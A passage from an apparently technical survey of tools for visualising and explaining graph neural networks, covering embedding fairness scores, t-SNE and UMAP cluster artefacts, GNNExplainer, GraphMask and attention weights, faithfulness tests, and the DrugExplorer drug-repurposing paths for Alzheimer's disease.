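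The first finding is less secure because, if the colours show the normalized scores, each embedding has its own scale. A typical node with a score of 10 per link would appear as 0.1 in an embedding whose worst node has 100, and as 0.5 in one whose worst node has 20. One extreme node could therefore make the rest of an embedding look fair. The finding of concentration in certain communities doesn't depend on this, because it comes from comparing nodes within one embedding.

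In the closer view, Rissaki and colleagues found that a person with friends in two communities had a high unfairness score because Node2Vec had placed those communities far apart. Geometry partly explains this score. If the person has equally many friends in two tight communities a distance $D$ apart, even the best position, halfway between them, gives an average squared distance of $D^2/4$ per friend, while someone whose friends all belong to one community can score close to zero. The high score shows that the person connects two communities, but whether they are worse off depends on how a recommender uses the embedding. The group definition has a more direct interpretation. For another person, most of the recommended friends were of the same gender, so a recommender built on that embedding would reinforce the existing pattern.

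BiaScope calculates its scores from the full embeddings and uses PCA only for the plot, so the projection can't affect the scores. An unscaled PCA plot can only shorten distances, so two communities that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the full embedding space. Distances in a close-up are still hard to judge because a small region fills the whole plot. The experts who tried BiaScope asked for an indication of scale, and the researchers added a small plot of all the embeddings with the enlarged region marked.

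### Neurons that didn't form clear clusters

Pichler, at TU Wien, used embeddings to sort neurons from fruit fly larvae by shape. Each neuron is a whole graph, a branching tree of points in three dimensions, which a graph transformer called GraphDINO turns into one embedding of 32 numbers. GraphDINO learns without labels and didn't group these neurons satisfactorily, so Pichler built a visual tool, NetDive, and a second model, GraphPAWS, that can also learn from a few labelled neurons.

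NetDive shows the embeddings in two linked scatter plots, which are three-dimensional to make clusters easier to separate. Selecting a point brings up images of that neuron. If the neuron looks out of place, the user can label it, retrain the model in the tool and inspect the new embeddings.

To test this, Pichler took 66 neurons that divide into four visually distinct groups, and labelled four, then eight, then twelve of them. Pichler scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and close to 0 when they agree no more than by chance. With k-means clustering, the index rose from 0.117 without labels to 0.317 with twelve. With clustering by Gaussian mixture models, it fell slightly in the first two rounds but rose overall from 0.152 to 0.225. But the plots showed no clear clusters after any round, and Pichler called the results "not yet convincing".

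That caution seems right because the evaluation included the labelled neurons, which made up 18% of the total by the last round. Chance also has a large effect at this scale. On another group of 26 neurons, five training runs with identical settings scored between 0.379 and 0.591, a range as large as the whole improvement with k-means. Some models scored well by coincidence even though they gave every neuron nearly the same embedding. The index alone gave no reason to suspect these models, but Pichler found and removed them after plotting the distributions of the embedding values and the training loss.

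A plot can also hide clusters that exist. NetDive uses PCA by default, following an earlier finding that users distrusted t-SNE and preferred methods that give the same picture every time. But PCA shortens distances, so separate clusters can overlap in the plot. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts widely use PCA to identify clusters, although it is poorly suited to this. Here the plots were probably right, because NetDive's clustering algorithms, which use all 32 numbers, also found only weak groups.

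### How t-SNE and UMAP create and hide clusters

The methods better suited to showing clusters can also show clusters that are barely there. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, explain why. For each point $i$, t-SNE converts distances into the probabilities that other points are its neighbours:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

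Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. t-SNE then looks for a flat arrangement of points with similar probabilities. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies each term in the fraction by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels out. The probabilities don't change, so neither does the set of pictures t-SNE can produce.

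Suppose a dataset has two clusters, with points 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart across clusters. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance makes the distances about 31.64 and 31.76, so the clusters almost disappear, but t-SNE can still draw exactly the same two clusters. Bergam and colleagues prove that for every dataset with a well-defined cluster score, there are others with arbitrarily weak separation that can produce the same t-SNE plot. They also built one from measurements of 2,638 cells, and its plot was hard to distinguish from the original.

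t-SNE can also produce strikingly different pictures from nearly identical data. The researchers showed this by taking 200 points that were all equally far apart, like the 513 points in the first section, and changing the squared distances in different ways by at most 1%. In another experiment, adding a single point at the centre of two real clusters destroyed them in the plot. Points far from all the others often ended up inside a cluster, which is a particular problem for developers looking for unusual nodes.

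These are partly worst cases. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE displays compact, well-separated clusters, which trained classifiers often produce. But a developer looking at a new embedding doesn't know in advance whether it has such clusters.

UMAP has similar problems. *DRtool* (2025) notes that both methods often produce clusters that aren't in the data, and that the sizes and positions of clusters can be unreliable. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* found that analysts commonly interpret the distances between clusters even when the method doesn't preserve them. The same caution applies to the scatter plots in GNNLens, RekomGNN and DrugExplorer.

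Researchers disagree about how far to trust the closeness of points in a UMAP or t-SNE plot. *Ptolemy* (2026), a tool that uses UMAP to map the steps of data analyses, treats closeness as the most reliable feature of the map, since UMAP is designed to preserve it. Larger distances can suggest that two items are unrelated but don't measure how different they are, and an empty region may be an artefact. Bergam and colleagues cite evidence that makes even closeness doubtful. Chari and Pachter found that t-SNE and UMAP plots of cell data often misrepresented which points were neighbours, and a later proof shows that any method with a fixed number of dimensions must do so for almost all datasets. Closeness is probably still the best clue in such a plot, but it needs checking for each point.

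### Checking a cluster outside the picture

The overlap measure from earlier in this section can do that. Suppose A's nearest nodes in the full embedding are B, C, F and G, but its nearest points on the screen are B, F, H and I. The overlap is again one third, but here it measures how much the picture distorts A's neighbourhood. A tool could fade points with low overlap or highlight a selected point's true nearest neighbours wherever they appear.

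*DRtool* checks whole clusters in the original space with a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the points without loops using the shortest possible total length of links. If two clusters are separate, the link between them is unusually long. In the impostor example, the link between the clusters would be 31.76 long, barely longer than the 31.64 of the links inside them, so a user would see that the separation in the plot was misleading.

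Even a real cluster may be unrelated to what an expert cares about. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed *LatentFlow* over five months with one computational chemist to connect clusters to chemistry in GNNs that predict the properties of molecules. The tool groups molecules by their embeddings and draws the groups as bands that split and merge between layers and between stages of training. For any group, it shows representative molecules, the substructures they share and their Tanimoto similarity, which for simple lists of substructures is the same calculation as the overlap above. A chemist can also draw a substructure and see which groups the molecules containing it are in. If they are spread across every group, the model hasn't organized its embeddings around that substructure, although it could still use the substructure in a prediction.

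For node predictions, developers can also test a suspected cause of an error by editing the input graph. If they suspect that two citations pulled a paper into the wrong cluster, they can delete those citations in *InteractiveGNNExplainer*, which shows an embedding plot beside the graph. Comparing the paper's nearest neighbours in the full embedding before and after the edit is more reliable than comparing its position in the plot, because a new projection can move a point even when its embedding has hardly changed.

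## Finding and testing the parts of the graph behind a prediction

*InteractiveGNNExplainer* highlights links found by an explanation method called GNNExplainer, and DrugExplorer shows paths found by another, GraphMask. Both methods look for the links a trained GNN needed for a prediction, without changing the GNN. Both can pick the wrong links, so users need to know how the methods select links and how to test the selection.

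### GNNExplainer's search for a small subgraph

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, write $G_c$ for the part of the input graph that can affect a node's prediction. Their method searches it for a small subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that shares as much information as possible with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S} \; MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

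$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty and equals zero when the model assigns all the probability to one class. The first term is the same for every subgraph, so the task is to find the subgraph that gives the least uncertain prediction when the model receives only that subgraph.

Checking every subgraph is impossible, since even 40 links allow about a trillion of them. GNNExplainer instead gives each link an adjustable number, and a sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. These values form the edge mask. With $A_c$ for the table of links, $X_c$ for the features and $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class, the method minimizes

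$$-\log P\big(Y = \hat{y} \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\; X = X_c\big)$$

where $M$ holds the adjustable numbers and $\odot$ multiplies each link by its mask value. Gradient descent changes the mask in small steps that make the predicted class more probable. A penalty on the mask's total size pushes unneeded links towards 0, and another term pushes each value towards either 0 or 1. GNNExplainer then discards links below a threshold and returns the rest. It can learn a similar mask for the features.

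This objective favours masks that hide evidence against the prediction. Suppose three of a paper's neighbours support the predicted topic and a fourth supports another. Hiding the fourth makes the predicted topic more probable, so the finished drawing would show only the three supporting neighbours. A user who sees a faint link can't tell whether it had no effect on the prediction or counted against it.

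Ying and colleagues tested the method on synthetic graphs with planted shapes. One has a base of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached, and a node's label depends on its position in a house, so the links of the house should be the explanation. Across four such graphs, GNNExplainer picked out the planted links 17.1% more accurately on average than the alternatives, and 43.0% more accurately on the hardest graph. On MUTAG, a set of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, it highlighted carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists know to be mutagenic. These results show that the highlights match what people know about the data, but a model could still have reached the right answer by another route.

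### Replacing messages with a baseline

GNNExplainer repeats its search for every prediction. GraphMask trains a small network once, which then judges for each link in each layer whether the GNN can do without the message. Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, adapted it for TxGNN, a GNN that ranks existing drugs as possible treatments for 17,080 diseases. For a message $m_i$ from node $i$ to node $j$, the network computes a gate $z$ that is either 1 or 0, and the GNN then receives

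$$\hat{m}_i = z \, m_i + (1 - z)\, b$$

The vector $b$ is a learned baseline, with one for each type of link in each layer. If the gate is 0, node $j$ receives $b$ from that neighbour. Because $b$ is the same for every closed link of that type in the layer, it carries no information specific to the neighbour.

Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the new prediction $\hat{p}$ near the original $p$:

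$$\min \; (\text{number of open gates}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\hat{p} - p)^2 \le \beta$$

A multiplier $\lambda$ raises the penalty whenever the gap exceeds the tolerance $\beta$. All gates start open, because closing them at random would change the predictions so much that training would mostly consist of undoing those changes. Each gate has a value between 0 and 1 before rounding, which TxGNN uses as the link's importance score.

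A prediction that becomes more confident also violates the constraint, so GraphMask should be less prone than GNNExplainer to hiding contrary evidence. But GraphMask uses one network and one multiplier for all predictions, so training can meet the tolerance overall and still miss it badly for a particular drug.

Methods that keep as few links as possible can leave out duplicate evidence. If either of two links is enough for a prediction, GNNExplainer's size penalty favors keeping only one, and perhaps not the same one each time. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which handles this with Shapley values. A Shapley value averages what a part adds to the prediction over different combinations of the other parts. Suppose the score is 0.4 with neither link and 0.9 with one or both. Each link adds 0.5 if it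 is added first and nothing if it is added second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. SubgraphX starts from the whole graph, prunes nodes step by step, and returns the connected subgraph with the highest value. Yuan and colleagues require the subgraph to be connected because people find separate pieces hard to understand, but this means the drawing can't show when a prediction depends on two distant pieces.

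### What attention weights measure

Graph attention networks calculate a weight for every neighbour as part of the prediction, so they appear to need no explanation method. A tool can just draw the weights. *InteractiveGNNExplainer* does this in a bar chart beside GNNExplainer's results and treats agreement between the two as a reason for more confidence.

Ying and colleagues object that a link's attention weight is the same whichever node's prediction the user wants explained. The link from paper A to paper B might be decisive for B and irrelevant to C, two steps away, but each attention head in a layer gives it a single weight for both predictions. The weights also leave out the node features, and it isn't obvious how to combine them across layers. When Ying and colleagues averaged them, the result missed rings in molecules and grids planted in synthetic graphs, though other ways of combining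 the layers might do better.

A more basic problem is that a weight measures how strongly the model counts a message, regardless of what the message contains. A neighbour with a weight of 0.7 and a message of 0.1 contributes 0.07, while one with a weight of 0.3 and a message of 0.9 contributes 0.27. The second neighbour contributes almost four times as much, but its line in the drawing would be less than half as thick.

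An advantage of attention weights is that they are part of the calculation, whereas GNNExplainer's mask is an estimate made afterwards. Attention weights accurately show how one layer weighted its inputs, but not whether a heavily weighted link affected the final prediction. Users can investigate that by removing the link. A weight's distance from the output may also affect how helpful it is. In the picture-question tool by Künzel and colleagues, the weights in the readout, one step from the answer, were more helpful.

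### Keeping the highlighted part and removing it

Researchers measure faithfulness by running the model on altered graphs. One test keeps only the highlighted part $G_S$ and checks whether it is sufficient for the prediction. Another removes $G_S$ and checks whether it was necessary. With $f$ for the model's score for the class it originally predicted,

$$\text{drop when kept alone} = f(G) - f(G_S)$$

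$$\text{drop when removed} = f(G) - f(G \setminus G_S)$$

Suppose a model gives a drug a score of 0.90 on the full graph, 0.88 with only the highlighted links and 0.40 without them. Keeping only the highlighted links lowers the score by 0.02, and removing them lowers it by 0.50. A faithful explanation should have a small first drop and a large second one, as here.

The two tests can also give conflicting results. If the score were 0.88 with only the highlighted links and 0.87 without them, the rest of the graph would contain evidence almost as good, which the drawing leaves out. If the score fell sharply in both tests, the highlighted links would matter only in combination with others that the drawing leaves out. The score can even rise when only the highlighted links are kept. A rise to 0.97 would suggest that the method had left out evidence against the prediction.

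Comparisons between explanations are fair only if they highlight the same number of links, because highlighting the entire graph gives a first drop of zero and explains nothing. A useful control is to remove the same number of links at random. If that lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.45, the drop to 0.40 from removing the highlighted links is little evidence that those links in particular matter.

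Other tests delete random links from one part of the graph or replace the rest of the graph with a piece of another graph. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation can be faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another. Tools should therefore state which test produced a faithfulness score.

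### The TxGNN test

Huang and colleagues applied both tests to TxGNN's medical knowledge graph, which has 123,527 nodes and about 8.1 million links. They measured performance by average precision (AUPRC), which is high when true drug–disease pairs rank near the top. AUPRC was 0.890 with the full graph and 0.886 with only the links whose importance was above 0.5, which made up 14.9% of the links on average. It fell to 0.628 with only the remaining 85.1%.

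GraphMask clearly found links that TxGNN relies on. The second result is more informative because GraphMask is trained to select links that preserve the predictions, but its training doesn't directly require the discarded links to perform badly. Huang and colleagues also compared their method with three others, including GNNExplainer, and found that its importance scores were the most stable under random changes to the graph. They conclude that the explanations accurately reflect the model's internal reasoning.

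That conclusion is too strong for the picture a pharmacologist sees, partly because an average can hide failures. If keeping only the highlighted links leaves 95 scores out of 100 unchanged and lowers the other five by 0.4, the average drop is only 0.02, but the explanation is badly wrong for those five drugs.

AUPRC also depends only on the order of the scores. If removing links halved every score, the AUPRC would stay the same, so a figure of 0.886 doesn't show that the individual scores stayed near their original values.

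The third problem is how much of the graph passed the test. If the 14.9% applies to the whole graph, it amounts to about 1.2 million links, while the drawing for one drug contains a handful of paths. The test supports the 1.2 million links as a group, but it doesn't show whether the few in the drawing would be enough for this prediction, or whether removing them would change it. To check, the tool would have to run the model for this drug and disease with only the displayed paths, then without them, and show beside the drawing how much the prediction drops each time.

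### Two ways to remove a link

"Removing" a link can mean deleting it and recalculating everything that depends on it, such as the number of neighbours, or leaving it in place and setting its message to zero. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) show in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that this choice can change which explanation looks better.

In the averaging example from the first section, deleting links and silencing messages give very different scores. The paper's own words scored 0.8 for its true topic, but averaging with its three neighbours, at a weight of 1/4 each, lowered the score to 0.3. Deleting the three links leaves the paper with only its link to itself, so its weight rises to 1 and the score becomes 0.8. Silencing the three messages leaves the weight at 1/4, so the score becomes $0.8/4 = 0.2$. With a cut-off of 0.5, deletion corrects the error, while silencing makes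 the score worse. GraphMask's approach, with a baseline of 0.5 in place of each message, would give a score of $(0.8 + 3 \times 0.5)/4 = 0.575$.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deleting a link and silencing it are equivalent if a model adds neighbours' messages with fixed weights. The two differ for GCNs and attention networks, which recalculate the weights of the remaining links after a deletion. On nine datasets, the researchers used a gradient method to rank links, once by the effect of deleting them and once by the effect of silencing them. In nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and model that allowed a meaningful comparison, each ranking scored higher when the test removed links the same way the ranking method had.

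Whether to delete a link or silence it depends on the question. Deleting it tests what the model would predict if the relation didn't exist, for example if a paper had never made a citation, while silencing it tests what one message contributed to the prediction. A developer who wants to know whether bad data caused an error probably needs deletion.

### Two comparisons of explanation methods

*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2023) presents GraphXAI, a library for testing explanation methods on graphs where the correct explanation is known. The paper compares eight methods with random highlighting. Its main synthetic graph has 13,150 nodes, and the planted shapes that determine the labels are again houses. Accuracy is the overlap between the highlighted part and the planted shapes, calculated the same way as the neighbour overlap in the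 previous section.

They also ran a version of the test that keeps the highlighted part, and measured

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new class probabilities are from the original ones. Zero means no change. For a model with two classes, a fall from 0.90 to 0.88 gives an unfaithfulness of 0.002, and a fall from 0.90 to 0.40 gives 0.42.

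| Method | Accuracy, nodes | Unfaithfulness, nodes | Accuracy, links | Unfaithfulness, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148 | 0.579 | 0.135 | 0.419 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 | 0.152 | 0.302 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.171 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.271 | 0.548 |

PGExplainer learns an edge mask like GNNExplainer's, but trains one network to produce masks for many predictions. No method did well on everything. GNNExplainer was less accurate than random highlighting for nodes and only slightly more accurate than it for links. Its unfaithfulness for nodes was 0.534, which means that the model typically made a very different prediction when given only the highlighted quarter of the nodes.

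The last two columns make it hard to choose a method. SubgraphX found the planted links best, but keeping only its links preserved the prediction less well than keeping random ones. PGExplainer showed the opposite pattern. This may be because the planted houses determine the labels, but the trained model partly uses something else. In that case, an explanation may identify either the houses or what the model uses, and a user checking the model needs the latter.

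The methods also did worse on larger structures. The explanations' unfaithfulness was about 60% lower when the planted shapes were triangles than when they were houses. On MUTAG, no method's overlap with the known chemical groups exceeded 0.085. GNNExplainer's overlap was 0.031, lower than the 0.044 for random highlighting.

*A Demonstration of Interpretability Methods for Graph Neural Networks* (Mobaraki and Khan, 2023) reports much better results for GNNExplainer. It presents gInterpreter, an interactive tool that puts 15 explanation methods in one program. Users choose a dataset, a GNN and a method, and see the scores beside the highlighted graph. The published results cover five of the methods, tested on MUTAG with two classifiers. Fidelity here is the loss of accuracy after masking the features that a method rates as important. GNNExplainer scored 0.481 on one classifier and 0.361 on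 the other, while the best of the other four methods scored 0.148 and 0.283.

Much of the conflict may come from differences between the tests. Mobaraki and Khan removed the highlighted part of the graph, while Agarwal and colleagues kept it or compared it with known chemistry. GNNExplainer may find atoms that the model needs, but not enough of them to support the prediction on their own. The two teams also used different classifiers, and SubgraphX and GraphMask weren't among the four methods that GNNExplainer beat in gInterpreter.

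Mobaraki and Khan also suggest that explanation methods perform better on a more accurate classifier, but their figures are mixed. On the more accurate model, GNNExplainer's fidelity fell, while fidelity rose for the other four methods, in one case from 0.004 to 0.253. A developer can't assume that a method that scores well on one GNN will work as well on another.

### Unstable and misleading explanations

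GNNExplainer starts from random mask values, so running it twice can give different results. Di Mauro and colleagues ran it five times on each graph and found that the rankings of links were often only weakly correlated. In a separate trial, the rankings had not reliably settled after 1,600 training steps, 16 times the number in the main experiment. A tool that draws the result of a single run hides this variation. It could instead run GNNExplainer ten times and draw links thicker the more often they were selected. A link that appears in nine runs deserves more attention than one that appears in three, although a method can make the same mistake every time.

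*NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025) applied several explanation methods to NuGraph2, a GNN for particle-physics data. None found subgraphs with good enough fidelity scores to represent the full graph, and the explanations were too large to be useful.

Self-explaining GNNs are meant to avoid these problems. One component selects a subgraph as the explanation and another makes the prediction from it, so the explanation should be what the model used. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) prove in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that such a model can be perfectly accurate while its explanations are unrelated to how it makes predictions.

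In an example from Azzolin and colleagues, a model must predict whether a graph contains more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, both irrelevant to the answer. The model's first component counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green one otherwise. The second component has learned that violet means "more blue". The prediction is always right, but the explanation shows only the violet or green node and leaves out the red and blue nodes that determined the answer. Removing a selected violet node changes the output because the second component relies on it, so the explanation also looks necessary. Azzolin and colleagues report that explanations like this can arise in ordinary training.

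To check whether faithfulness tests catch explanations unrelated to a model's decision, the researchers deliberately built models that give such explanations. On MUTAG, the standard removal test rejected only 4% to 5% of them. A test that replaces the rest of the graph with part of another graph rejected 99% on MUTAG but at most 3% in the red-and-blue example. The researchers' own test, which alters the rest of the graph in many ways, rejected at least 94% on MUTAG and about half in the red-and-blue example. GNNExplainer can't fail in quite this way, because the model it explains never receives its output. But people use many of the same tests to judge its explanations, so a good score is weaker evidence than it appears.

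### Editing the graph and running the model again

Users can also change the graph themselves. In *InteractiveGNNExplainer*, the user selects a node, looks at its neighbours and GNNExplainer's scores, and guesses what caused the prediction. The user then adds or removes a node or link. The tool reruns the model and the explanation method on the new graph and updates every view.

The published example concerns paper 1536 in Cora, a "Theory" paper that a two-layer GCN classified as "Neural Networks". The model had made the same mistake for three of the paper's four neighbours. GNNExplainer scored three of the four links at 0.74 and the other at 0.73, so there was no reason to suspect one more than another. The designers removed the link to paper 2580, one of the misclassified neighbours, and the prediction changed to "Theory".

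This shows that the original prediction depended on the link. The designers also take it as confirmation of GNNExplainer's scores and as evidence that errors spread from neighbour to neighbour. Both claims need more support. If the scores are right, removing any of the other three links should have a similar effect, but the example doesn't include those trials. A GCN passes on features and embeddings, not predicted topics, so the neighbours' wrong predictions may not have caused this one. They may all have the same cause, such as vocabulary that the whole group shares.

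Deleting the link removed paper 2580's direct input to paper 1536, but it also increased the weight of paper 1536's own numbers in each layer. That weight was 1/5 when the paper had four links plus its link to itself, and 1/4 after the deletion. The extra weight on its own words may have corrected the prediction, in which case deleting a link to a correctly classified neighbour could have worked too. The user could check by deleting each of the four links in turn, restoring it each time, and recording the scores. Scores are more informative than labels because a prediction close to the boundary between two topics can change after a trivial edit.

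The highlights could also disagree with the result of a user's edit, even if the mask were perfect. The tool uses the GNNExplainer implementation from the PyTorch Geometric library, and according to Di Mauro and colleagues, its mask reduces the messages after the model has calculated the weights. The edit deletes the link before that calculation.

A second example compares how a GCN and an attention network explain the same correct prediction in CiteSeer, another citation graph. The attention network's explanation had fewer important neighbours. However, the description of the GCN's side of the comparison is partly hypothetical, and a compact explanation isn't necessarily faithful. The user could test both explanations by deleting the links highlighted for each model. The designers did not test the tool with users, and each edit requires rerunning the full model, which would be slow on a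 large graph.

### Relating small patterns to a classifier's output

Editing one link at a time is less practical when the model classifies whole graphs and the user wants to understand thousands of predictions. *ML-Assisted Visual Analytics for Reasoning Complex Networks* (Lu, 2026) presents GNNAnatomy, which searches for small patterns associated with a class. It counts the graphlets in each graph. Graphlets are shapes made of a few nodes, such as a triangle, a star or a short chain. It then trains a simpler model, called a surrogate, to approximate the GNN's output from the graphlet frequencies.

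The user first selects groups of graphs to compare, and the tool ranks the graphlets by how well they explain the classification. The user then picks a promising graphlet and checks it with a factual measure of whether it supports the class and a counterfactual measure of whether the class would change without it. A final view shows how the graphlet affects the structure of the whole graph.

Lu applies GNNAnatomy to discussion threads from Reddit, MUTAG molecules and synthetic graphs with house shapes. The Reddit threads suit the method well because, as Ying and colleagues observed, two or three people reply to many others in question-and-answer threads, while ordinary discussions branch like a tree. A user could therefore expect star-shaped graphlets to rank highly for question-and-answer threads and check whether they do.

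A high rank alone doesn't show that the GNN uses a graphlet, because graphlet frequencies are related to each other and to the size of the graph. If question-and-answer threads are also longer, the GNN might be using their length, and the surrogate could still match its output by counting star graphlets. The counterfactual measure is meant to separate these explanations. The surrogate must also agree with the GNN. If it reproduces only 80% of the GNN's predictions, its ranking of graphlets is a poor guide to the other 20%.

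Counting graphlets by shape alone ignores the types of atoms in a molecule. The nitrogen and two oxygens of an NO₂ group form a chain of three nodes, as do any three carbon atoms in a row. Both count as the same graphlet, even though an NO₂ group is a known sign of mutagenicity. GNNExplainer highlights specific atoms, so it can distinguish the two.

### Graphs unlike the training data

All these tests run the model on altered graphs, which it may never have learned to handle. Deleting a bond can leave a chemically invalid molecule. Keeping 15% of a knowledge graph leaves most nodes with far fewer links than they had in training. When a user of *InteractiveGNNExplainer* adds a paper, the tool copies its features from a template or sets them all to zero. Setting them to zero represents a paper without any words, which is unlike anything in Cora.

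A model still gives a prediction for a graph with links removed, sometimes a confident one, as Künzel's model did for the elephant picture without a scene graph. If a score falls from 0.90 to 0.40 after the highlighted links are removed, the cause may be the lost evidence or the model's response to an unusual graph, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

Di Mauro and colleagues review several remedies that researchers have tried. One is to retrain the GNN on graphs with links removed, so that such graphs are no longer unfamiliar to it. This shows whether the remaining links contain enough information for a model to learn from, but the retrained model may work differently from the one the user wants to check. Another is to remove random portions of the highlighted part instead of all of it, which keeps the altered graphs closer to the originals.

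In an interactive tool, users can make small, realistic edits to a graph, such as replacing a citation with one to another paper on the same topic. gInterpreter requires edited graphs to be valid for their field. It can also display what Mobaraki and Khan call isomers of a molecule, which are molecules with a similar structure but some different atoms or bonds and a different class. Comparing predictions for two real molecules avoids chemically impossible ones, but the two may differ in several ways at once.

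Even a realistic edit shows only how the model responds. Lu's dissertation also describes a tool that predicts risk for cancer patients from the network of staff who care for them, and lets users simulate changes to that network. Adding a nurse might lower the predicted risk, but the real effect on a patient could be quite different, because hospitals may assign more nurses to some kinds of patients than to others.

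## Showing drug experts the paths behind a prediction

Doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other diseases, but researchers usually have to test it in the laboratory, in animals and in clinical trials to find out whether it works against them. Wang and colleagues estimate that developing a new drug takes 13 to 15 years and costs $2 billion to $3 billion, while repurposing an existing one takes about half the time and a quarter of the money. A GNN can score every drug for a disease, but even the top 1% of the 7,957 drugs in TxGNN's knowledge graph is about 80 candidates, so experts have to pick a few of them.

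Drug experts normally check a prediction by asking how the drug could act on the disease, so DrugExplorer shows them paths, like the one from ibuprofen through COX to pain, instead of lists of neighbours. Experts can also look up each link in a path.

### How MetaMatrix works

A DrugExplorer user first chooses a disease, and the tool lists the drugs that the model ranks highest for it. A t-SNE plot of all the drugs highlights the predicted ones, so the user can lasso a group with similar embeddings. MetaMatrix then shows the explanations. Each column is a drug, each row is a meta-path, and the number in a cell is how many of that drug's paths follow that meta-path.

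Clicking a row expands it into individual paths. In an example about depression, the part of the matrix for two predicted drugs, clozapine and clomipramine, would look roughly like this:

| Row | Clozapine | Clomipramine |
|---|---|---|
| **drug → protein → disease** | 2 | 1 |
| clozapine → HTR7 → depression | 1 | |
| clozapine → HTR2C → depression | 1 | |
| clomipramine → HTR2C → depression | | 1 |

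Both drugs connect to depression through the protein HTR2C, and clozapine also connects through HTR7. (The real display replaces a name with a ditto mark if it repeats the one above, which makes shared proteins easy to spot.) Clozapine ranks higher, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra protein may be the reason. However, the drugs differ in other ways too, and the matrix can't separate the effects of these differences.

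Users can sort the columns by score or group them by embedding similarity, which lets them compare whole families of drugs. They can filter out links with low importance scores, open a drug's entry in the DrugBank database, and hide meta-paths they find unconvincing. For example, a path might connect two proteins because both are absent from the same part of the body, which is much weaker evidence than both taking part in the same pathway.

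A large number in a cell is not necessarily strong evidence, because paths multiply quickly when they pass through a common node. If a drug targets five proteins, a disease involves 50 others, and all 55 occur in the liver, there are $5 \times 50 = 250$ paths through the liver, although the graph contains only 55 facts about where the proteins occur. In the depression example, a meta-path through anatomy has between 11 and 20 paths per drug, while the direct route through one protein has only one or two.

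Hiding the anatomy row removes this clutter, but it doesn't change the prediction. If the model relied heavily on anatomy, hiding that row will make the explanation look more convincing to an expert than it should.

### Two groups of drugs for Alzheimer's disease

Wang and colleagues demonstrate DrugExplorer on Alzheimer's disease. The largest cluster of predicted drugs contains treatments for type 2 diabetes, including repaglinide, tolbutamide and metformin. This is a reasonable lead, because some research has found a lower risk of dementia among people with diabetes who take such drugs. (The benefit could come from controlling the diabetes, in which case the drugs might do nothing for a patient without it.)

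The user selects repaglinide and expands its rows. Two of the paths are:

- repaglinide → PPARG → Alzheimer's disease
- repaglinide → CYP2C8 → ibuprofen → BCL2 → Alzheimer's disease

The second path connects repaglinide to ibuprofen through CYP2C8, an enzyme that breaks down drugs. The path shows that the body disposes of the two drugs in a similar way, which is no reason to expect similar benefits. Wang and colleagues interpret it to mean that repaglinide shares a target with ibuprofen, which reduced signs of Alzheimer's in a study of mice. DrugExplorer labels the link to CYP2C8 "drug targets", the same label it gives the link to PPARG. A pharmacologist would probably notice the difference between the two links, but a specialist in Alzheimer's might not.

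Another cluster contains pergolide and orphenadrine, which doctors have used for Parkinson's disease. MetaMatrix immediately shows that this group is different, because it has neither of the two meta-paths above. Its paths are longer, such as:

pergolide → HTR2B → nucleoplasm → PPARG → Alzheimer's disease

The nucleoplasm is the material inside a cell's nucleus, which contains many proteins. Two proteins found there may have nothing else in common, so this path hardly describes a mechanism.

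Wang and colleagues report that some research warns against using orphenadrine and pergolide in Alzheimer's disease. They call both drugs anticholinergic, which means they block the chemical messenger acetylcholine, and cite a cohort study of anticholinergic drugs and new cases of Alzheimer's. A cohort study can show an association without showing that the drugs cause harm. Orphenadrine also warrants caution because standard Alzheimer's drugs such as donepezil work by raising acetylcholine, which orphenadrine blocks. Pergolide, however, imitates dopamine and isn't an anticholinergic, so the warning has little relevance to it.

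As Wang and colleagues say, the example shows why people need to check a model's predictions, but the warning came from the medical literature and nothing in the paths indicated it. A link labelled "targets" doesn't show whether a drug activates or blocks a protein, or whether the effect is good for the patient. Pergolide left the US market in 2007 because it could damage heart valves, probably by activating HTR2B, the first protein in the path above.

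A close connection between a drug and a disease can be a reason to avoid the drug. TxGNN's graph contains 30,675 contraindications (diseases in which a drug is inadvisable) and only 9,388 approved uses. Both DrugExplorer's model and TxGNN can predict either relation, so a tool could display the two scores side by side. If a drug scored 0.8 as a treatment and 0.9 as a contraindication, the expert would know to look for harm first.

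### TxGNN Explorer and diseases without a treatment

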